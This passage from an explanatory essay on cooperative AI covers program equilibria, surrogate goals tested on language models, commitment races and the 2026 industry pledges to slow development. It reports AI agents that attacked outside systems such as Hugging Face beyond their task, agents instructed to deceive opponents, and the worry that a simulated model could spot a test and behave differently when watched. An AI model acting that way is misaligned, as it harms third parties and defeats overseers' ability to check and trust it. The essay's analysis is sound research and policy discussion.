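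Oesterheld likens the program to Tit for Tat. The simulations take the place of earlier rounds, and the 90% chance of a further simulation corresponds to the weight *w* in the repeated game. The program also loses little to a defector, earning 0.9 on average instead of 1.

The method becomes harder with three players. A program that simulates both of the others 90% of the time starts 1.8 new simulations on average, and each of those does the same, so the number can grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. Simulation can then sustain any outcome that gives every player more than its minimum. Without shared random numbers, it cannot sustain some of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

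Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defect. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of P existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The programs can prove this by reading each other's code. By Löb's theorem, a proof of P then exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

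Oesterheld told Filan that a version of this argument still works when the programs limit the length of the proofs they search for, as long as the limit is high enough. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a proof-based program and Oesterheld's simulating program also cooperate with each other, so developers may not have to choose the same method.

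### Redirecting threats

Commitment also makes threats more credible. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements in 2022 partly in response to this danger. A safe Pareto improvement changes how delegates, such as AI agents, play a game so that every principal is at least as well off, whatever the delegates would have done otherwise.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. An AI agent makes Bob's decisions, and he can give it a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats. He makes the agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same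 and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob's business suffers no harm.

Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in, but that would hurt Alice, and she might carry out her threat anyway. The surrogate goal leaves her no worse off, but it gives her no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat.

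The same idea works in the game of chicken. Two drivers could agree to toss a coin over who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe a deal that doesn't depend on such expectations. The players still choose between "dare" and "swerve", but they bind themselves in advance to carry out a milder action for each combination. The first player's payoff comes first:

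| | Original game | Substitute game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5 in the substitute. The incentives keep the same structure, so the players should make the same choices, and neither can end up worse off.

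The players produce the new payoffs by using an option that the second player would never choose alone, which is to concede outright. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0. If the first player chooses "dare" and the second chooses "swerve", the second concedes and the first transfers 3 to it, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both choose "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

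Players without such an option can sell a claim to an outsider. In the original game, a crash costs the two players 18 in total, while swerving together earns them 6. They agree that if both choose "dare", they will swerve anyway and pay the outsider the difference of 24. Choosing "dare" is as risky as before, so their behaviour shouldn't change, and they keep what the outsider pays in advance for the claim. If each player dares one time in six, the claim is worth 24/36, or about 0.67.

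In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) use programs that renegotiate. If the default programs would reach a wasteful outcome and both players' programs support renegotiation, the programs move to an outcome that is better for both players.

A game often allows several safe improvements, and each player may prefer a different one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared methods on 50,000 random games of each size they studied. Allowing payments made improvements available more often but also tended to make choosing among them harder. The players still have to bargain over which improvement to adopt, although if they fail, they can play the original game.

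### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, including one in which a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing. In a second version of each scenario, the threat was to burn the same amount of money. A successful method would make the model give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

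Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. A method with three steps did much better:

1. The model checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as an ordinary one.
3. The model responds to the rewritten scenario in a new conversation that does not mention surrogate goals.

The new conversation matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, matched the ordinary responses slightly better than the three-step method but had larger side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, fine-tuning shifted the probability of the model's choices by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the three-step method.

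The models were old, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and they were poor at judging threats. In early trials even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers added instructions against doing so. The experiment also covered only Bob's side of the problem. Surrogate goals work only if Alice believes the agent has them, and no agent in the experiment had to be convinced of that.

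### Disclosing information on conditions

A surrogate goal reduces the damage when bargaining fails, while conditional disclosure aims to prevent the failure by dealing with private information. In the territory example, A might be able to prove that it has the weapon but stay silent because the proof would help B build a defence.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed programs that disclose private information only if the other side's program commits to a suitable response. A's program could reveal the weapon if B's program commits to using the information only to set the terms of a deal. B's program would then offer A at least 60, and the two sides would avoid a war in which they would lose 40 in total. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, such programs can reach outcomes that waste nothing.

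An agent's code can prove the lowest price the agent will accept, because the agent will act on that number, but it cannot prove that a weapon exists, which would take an inspection or a trusted sensor. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that revealing a model's source code may be impractical and that different parties' commitments may be incompatible.

### Readable code and opaque networks

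Most of these results concern programs of a few lines. The most capable AI systems are neural networks with billions of numerical settings, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large network will do, which is a serious problem for proof-based cooperation.

Simulation works even when a program cannot interpret its opponent, because it only has to run the opponent and observe the result. But a developer would have to let a rival run its model, or find a third party that both trust to run it. The simulated system must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, or it could cooperate there and defect in the real interaction. This is easy to ensure for a short program that receives only the opponent's code, but much harder for a model that can look for signs of a test.

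Another difficulty is showing that the published code is the code that runs. Smart contracts, programs that run on a shared public ledger, solve this for simple deals such as releasing a payment when goods arrive, but they cannot easily run a large neural network.

Developers will also want to keep some code secret. Oesterheld told Filan that a charity could publish the program that divides its donations, but the owner of a trading program has good reason to hide it because competitors could profit from reading it. Readable commitments are therefore most promising where both sides can gain and a small, separate program can make the decision.

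### Language models in open-source games

A language model can partly get around its own opacity by writing such a program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand strategic code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was mostly following the logic rather than just recognising famous strategies. Models have improved since then, so reading short programs is unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

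The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open model, write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the coin game from the LOLA experiments, and it could read its opponent's code. The agents then saw the results and the opponent's program and wrote new versions, for ten matches in all. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

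The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderate amounts to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the payoffs to simulate evolution, in which types that earn more than average become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over regardless of the starting mix.

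These results show that models can write competent strategies when others can read their code, but are weak evidence that readable code makes agents cooperate. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and later relied more on the record of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of Tit for Tat, which can sustain cooperation even when all code is secret. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which reinforcement learners that were transparent to each other did not learn to cooperate.

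### Commitment races

Even perfect commitment can make things worse if each side wants to commit first. Suppose A publishes its program before B does. A's program cooperates 60% of the time if B's program always cooperates, and otherwise it always defects. If B accepts, B earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, and A earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. A could demand more. If its program cooperated just over a third of the time, B would still gain slightly by accepting, and A would earn about 4.3.

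B has the same opportunity, so both have a reason to hurry. If each publishes a demand like this before reading the other's, both programs defect and both players earn 1. Daniel Kokotajlo called this danger the commitment races problem in 2019. Agents in such a race are rewarded for committing before they have learned what others want or thought through the consequences. In a military dispute, two incompatible commitments could lead to war.

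Tennenholtz's set-up avoids the race because both players submit their programs simultaneously, but developers will release their systems at different times. The race can also begin before the agents meet. If an owner knows that others will read the lowest price its agent accepts, it has a reason to raise that price, and rival owners can do the same until no deal is possible.

Safe Pareto improvements can make a clash of commitments less harmful, but by design they don't change the players' choices, so the clash remains just as likely.

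### Agents with different standards of fairness

Agents can also fail to agree when neither is greedy and neither has anything to hide. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate this with two people who want to attend a concert together but have different tastes:

| | B picks Bach | B picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
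| A picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the larger total, 5 against 4. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, a standard that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. All three rules treat the players impartially. If one developer trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to protect the worse-off player, both agents may insist on their own rule and get nothing, even if they can read each other's code perfectly.

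An agent could avoid this by accepting any deal that is better than nothing, but others would then offer it as little as possible. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that agents may therefore commit to refusing offers they consider unfair. Agents may also clash because they start with different beliefs, such as when one thinks its own threat is credible and the other thinks it is a bluff.

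Human bargaining offers some evidence that standards of fairness depend on upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Torges cites research in which average offers by Western students were usually between 42% and 48% of the sum, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Language models learn from much of the same text, which may make their standards more alike. But that text contains many ideas of fairness, and later training can favour different ones in different models.

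Stastny and colleagues built agents that can follow several fairness rules and look for one that both sides accept. These agents cooperated significantly more often in small simulated games. But flexibility makes an agent easier to exploit. When an agent that accepts either of two rules meets one that accepts only its favourite, they settle on that favourite. Each developer therefore has a reason to make its own agent less flexible, and if they all do so, the gain in cooperation is lost.

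### Why developers may have to coordinate

Torges doubts that greater intelligence would be enough to solve this problem. To choose between two fairness rules, the agents need a further principle, but each candidate principle may favour one agent, so they then have to bargain over the principle. Advanced agents might reason their way to a rule that both find acceptable, but nothing guarantees that training will produce agents that reason this way.

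Torges thinks developers are better placed to solve the problem before they deploy their systems. They don't yet know which rule would benefit them most, but they can see that they would all lose from a serious conflict. This makes their choice more like deciding which side of the road to drive on. They could agree on a common fairness rule and on how their systems should identify and punish violations. They could also train their systems in similar bargaining environments, or give them the same written guidance for high-stakes negotiations. A more ambitious option is to build one joint system. This would remove the need for bargaining between systems, but the developers would have to agree on what it should do and who should control it.

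Compatible systems may also emerge without an agreement. Developers might notice that their early systems bargain badly with each other and adjust them, or they might all adopt the same bargaining software from another company. But similar training does not guarantee compatibility. Torges cites an example from Stastny and colleagues in which the same training procedure produced incompatible agents because of random differences at the start.

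An agreement on bargaining standards should be easier to keep than an agreement to slow down. A developer may gain by secretly speeding up, but one that switches to an incompatible fairness rule usually harms itself as well as others. Reaching an agreement on standards is harder than keeping it, because each developer may hold out for the rule that favours it, especially if it expects the others to give way. In a close race, developers may also finish training their systems before they know which rule their rivals have chosen.

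Torges suggests shared tournaments in which systems from different developers bargain with each other before deployment. These would expose incompatible standards while developers can still change them. Another option is to require developers to test each new system against those already in use. Later developers would then have to adapt to earlier ones, which would reduce clashes. But whoever deployed first would set the standard, so the rule could also encourage developers to rush.

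## The case for restraint by agreement among developers

An agreement to slow down is harder to keep than one on bargaining standards, but many people who build AI believe it has to come first.

Advocates of restraint reason that competition among developers determines how much care goes into every AI system. Teaching agents to reciprocate and building commitments that others can inspect both take time and money. A developer that fears falling behind will spend them on capability instead, so research on cooperation may go unused when it matters most. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that leading developers had agreed by July that they might soon need to slow down, but none could risk doing so alone.

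### How a race reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this worry into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.
3. Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
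4. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much a team's skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is small, even a weak team can win by skimping.

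Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. The *n* teams then all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ.
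- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs the team ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain from a further cut equals the loss, which happens when safety *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same *e* and μ, the chance of disaster is 80%. Every team would be better off if all of them took full precautions, but each would then gain by cutting its own a little.

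Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability, and that the most capable team leads the next by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up gets about *s* − Δ by overtaking and *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader cuts its safety to that level. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader sets its safety at 0.2, and disaster follows 80% of the time.

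In a third case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to races with μ = 2 and shows the probability of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
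| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually make the race riskier. Less obviously, knowing where rivals stand can also add risk. A team that knows nothing about its rivals has to plan for an average one, but a leader that sees a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

The pattern has exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Sharing information can also lower the risk when both skill and enmity matter little. With two teams and *e* and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if they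 know each other's.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, refined this result in a model of states that race to deploy a dangerous military technology. In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let races differ in how much a small lead raises the chance of victory, and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead raises it more. They also found that when states reveal their capabilities, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart and harder if they turn out to be close. The 2013 model has a similar pattern, in which a leader takes full precautions if it is ahead by at least *e* and less than full precautions if its lead is smaller.

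These results complicate any agreement, because somebody has to check that the parties are keeping it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, and they note that secrecy hinders trust. Limiting what inspectors disclose can ease this conflict. An inspector who reports only whether a company followed its safety rules gives rivals less reason to race than one who also reveals how capable the company's next model is.

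### Five conditions for cooperation

Teams in the race model can't make agreements. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked when competing companies would cooperate. They defined cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else.

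Let *p* be the probability that a company assigns to its rival's cooperation. Let *a* be the company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. Cooperating is worthwhile if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In the stag hunt, where *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, this requires *p* to be above 50%. The first of the five conditions, high trust, is a high value of *p*. Each of the others reduces the amount of trust that cooperation takes:

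| Condition | Change to the stag hunt | Trust must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth more | *a* rises from 3 to 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure: cooperating alone costs less | *b* rises from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage: defecting alone gains less | *c* falls from 2 to 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside: mutual defection is worse | *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, and something has to change the payoffs first.

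Askell and colleagues use the conditions to explain why some races are worse than others. When the leading companies in a race are close together, each gains more by defecting, so each has less reason to trust the others. A company that underestimates the danger also expects to gain more from speed, which makes its cautious rivals less willing to hold back.

Drug companies also want to reach the market first, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Industries can also regulate themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice, and it has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues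 suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear programme and can impose real penalties.

Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which is not true in every market. Companies that enter later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The race may also have no fixed end, in which case companies deal with each other repeatedly and can punish one another for defecting. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played only once.

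### What a promise needs in order to work

A promise deters cheating only if others can notice a breach and punish it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. If others notice a breach with probability *q* and then impose a penalty *F*, the company loses *qF* on average, so *qF* has to exceed 2 to deter it. A penalty slightly above 2 is enough if every breach is noticed, but if only one in four is, the penalty has to exceed 8.

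In 2026, developers and governments made several statements and commitments about slowing AI development. These differ in what the parties promised, what happens to a party that breaks its promise, and whether outsiders could detect the breach.

### From a petition to embedded evaluators

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list of signatories has 1,134 entries from the first day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei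 (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*).

The statement matters mainly because it showed that staff at rival companies had the same worry. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation can depend on common knowledge that several parties share a concern. The statement does not commit its signatories to slowing anything down, though.

Chief executives also voiced support. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios. That month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that by September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body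 that would test advanced models before deployment. Such a body could make checking routine, but the talks do not bind any of the companies.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the growth of capabilities now. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

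Amodei also said he had changed his mind since 2023, when he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can now study these behaviors, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

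1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
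3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. This is the most concrete of the year's promises, because outsiders can see whether the evaluators are there and the evaluators can see whether the company follows its rules. But no law or contract with rivals stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

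Anthropic could take this step alone at little risk, because evaluators do not by themselves slow a company down. A company that slowed its research alone would risk much more if rivals refused to follow. The commitment is therefore weak evidence that any company would accept a real limit on speed, though the evaluators could later help to verify one.

### Agreements among companies

Six companies signed a joint document on 29 September, after a meeting with President Trump. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the signatures of the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and of OpenAI's president, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. It recommends four practices:

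- internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and can block cyberattacks by models;
- a dedicated team to run those controls;
- an external auditor to check that they work;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

Representatives of the companies are also to meet regularly to set standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that it has no legal force and names no auditors. The White House announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An auditor could establish whether a company's controls work, but the company appoints the auditor and the reports go to its own board, so rivals and the public may never learn the result. None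 of the four practices limits how fast a company may advance.

The accord resembles the chemical industry's programme more than the nuclear one, because no regulator backs it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the text does refer to future "laws or regulations", and Amodei called the accord only "a start". On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. An independent board committee should catch this kind of failure, but only if it learns of the warnings and is willing to act.

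An agreement to slow development might be illegal. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers, and a joint slowdown can look like collusion even if it is meant to protect the public. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

A more specific and binding private agreement would restrain companies more effectively, but it would also look more like a cartel. This legal risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, which makes them harder to check. A government could resolve the conflict by imposing a limit itself or by explicitly permitting the companies to agree on one.

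In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed to ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as principles for guiding responsible development, which is a much weaker commitment than a limit on its speed.

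### Agreements between governments

Four days before the White House accord, the US government announced an agreement with China to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The announcement followed a summit in Washington between Trump and Xi Jinping. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

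Such a channel could prevent a disaster if an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, because the two governments could establish that nobody had ordered the attack before either retaliated. But the announcement only describes a way to communicate and doesn't require either government to show restraint. Neither can use the channel to verify what the other says, and a government that wants to hide an incident can stay silent.

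Even the commitment to talk initially rested on the White House's account alone, as Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi did say that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

### The turn to legislation

In his November essay, Amodei went beyond voluntary steps and outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them.

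Unlike the earlier promises, a law could apply to companies that never volunteered and give a regulator the power to inspect and punish. It would also remove much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal limit are not conspiring with one another.

So far the essay binds nobody, and the political prospects are uncertain. According to Duball, Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Some members want to act. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), Congressman Gottheimer calls for "clear, mandatory rules of the road".

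An agreement to limit the pace of AI development must also define how to measure that pace. Askell and colleagues warn that if an agreement is vague, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. Two companies that measure progress differently could each believe that they are complying and that the other is cheating.

### Three objections

Critics can point out that a leading company has an interest in slowing everyone down, because it stays in front if all companies advance at the same rate. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which may reassure a leader more than a company trying to catch up. The sums involved are large. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose existential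 risks.

Amodei's defence is the "race to the top", in which a company's good practices put pressure on its rivals. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This would raise the payoff from cooperating, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits. Amodei also admits that the approach works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

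A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, so whether its terms bind the proposer as tightly as its rivals is a better test than motive. Companies that are behind may also need something in return for agreeing. *The IAEA Solution*, a model published by the research organisation GovAI, describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. When being ahead is very valuable, whether such a pact can work depends on how far ahead the leader is. None of the 2026 pledges offers laggards such a trade.

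The objection to private control is harder to answer. The pace of AI affects how soon patients get new treatments and how soon workers lose their jobs, and nobody elected the companies to set it. Under the White House accord, the companies set the standards, choose the auditors and judge the results. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks, as Duball reported. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and his legislative outline is partly a response to this criticism, but the companies still make the decision as long as Congress does not act.

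The third objection is that American restraint would help China, and the race model partly supports it. With *e* = 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.6 takes precautions of 0.6. If the leader pauses and its advantage shrinks to 0.3, competition lowers its precautions to 0.3. A pause by one side can therefore make the rest of the race more dangerous, unless the leader uses the time to make its AI safer without losing speed.

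Amodei accepts the premise. In November he called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export restrictions on advanced chips. The restrictions may preserve the American lead, which in the model allows more safety, but they may also increase enmity, which allows less. Beijing could also see a proposal to slow down as a request to accept second place.

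How a laggard would respond is uncertain. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model published by GovAI, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A capable and highly hostile laggard may use it while still behind. Agreements with China are therefore most valuable where they reduce hostility, but without a way to verify compliance, governments will also find those agreements the hardest to reach. Later proposals combine restraint with verification, deterrence and resilience.

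### Which obstacles have moved

Of the five conditions, shared downside changed most in 2026. Developers had long discussed the dangers of a race in the abstract. After the attack on Hugging Face, they could point to a real failure, and Amodei urged every leading company to act as if it had happened to them. OpenAI also faces a class action over the incident, according to Duball, and a judgment against it would give other companies a financial reason for caution.

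The shared benefit of a slowdown has probably grown as well, because extra time is more useful when researchers know what to do with it. Amodei's argument that current models are worth studying is plausible, but the benefit depends on companies using the time for safety work rather than making the same mistakes later.

Trust between the companies has improved less than one might expect from the number of signatures. Companies now know that many people at rival companies share their concerns, and one company has let evaluators in. But the reports of ignored warnings at OpenAI gave rivals a reason to doubt that executives will keep their company's promises under pressure. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reported in the same article that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

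The risk of slowing down alone has hardly changed. A company that does so can still lose customers, staff and investors, and no agreement signed in 2026 compensates it or requires its rivals to wait. Companies have therefore been much more willing to be open about their safety work than to slow down.

The advantage of defecting may even have grown. If AI speeds up AI research, a company that breaks an agreement for a few months could turn a small lead into a large one before the others respond. Threats of later punishment then deter less, as in a game played only once. Trust cannot solve that problem, even if developers' statements are sincere. A national law with inspections and heavy penalties could reduce the advantage for companies within one country, but no comparable authority governs both the United States and China.

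## The case that cooperative AI is unnecessary or not enough

Research on cooperation among AI systems or their developers assumes that cooperation will be scarce unless somebody works on it, and that more of it will make people safer. Sceptics deny one or the other. Some expect well-made AI systems to cooperate without special research. Others doubt that more than one power will remain, or fear that AI systems could trade smoothly with each other while people lose control.

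### Whether alignment already covers the problem

Suppose developers solve alignment, so that each AI system reliably tries to do what its principal wants. Wars and deadlocks destroy things that principals value, so each system has a reason to look for a deal. A system that negotiates better than any human should find deals that humans would miss, and it should warn its principal before a risky policy ends in disaster. On this view, general progress in AI supplies the skill, alignment ensures that the system uses it for its principal, and research on cooperation adds little. Dafoe coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

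Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine where this reasoning could fail in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* They consider only conflicts that the principals would reject on reflection. Technical research on conflict can help to prevent these if two conditions hold:

1. Capable AI systems do not always avoid conflict, even though it is costly.
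2. Alignment is not enough to prevent such conflicts, or research on conflict can help even where alignment has failed.

The first condition can hold when one side has private information. In the earlier example of a disputed territory, a more intelligent or more loyal B would have taken the same 25% risk of war, because B could not find out whether A had the secret weapon.

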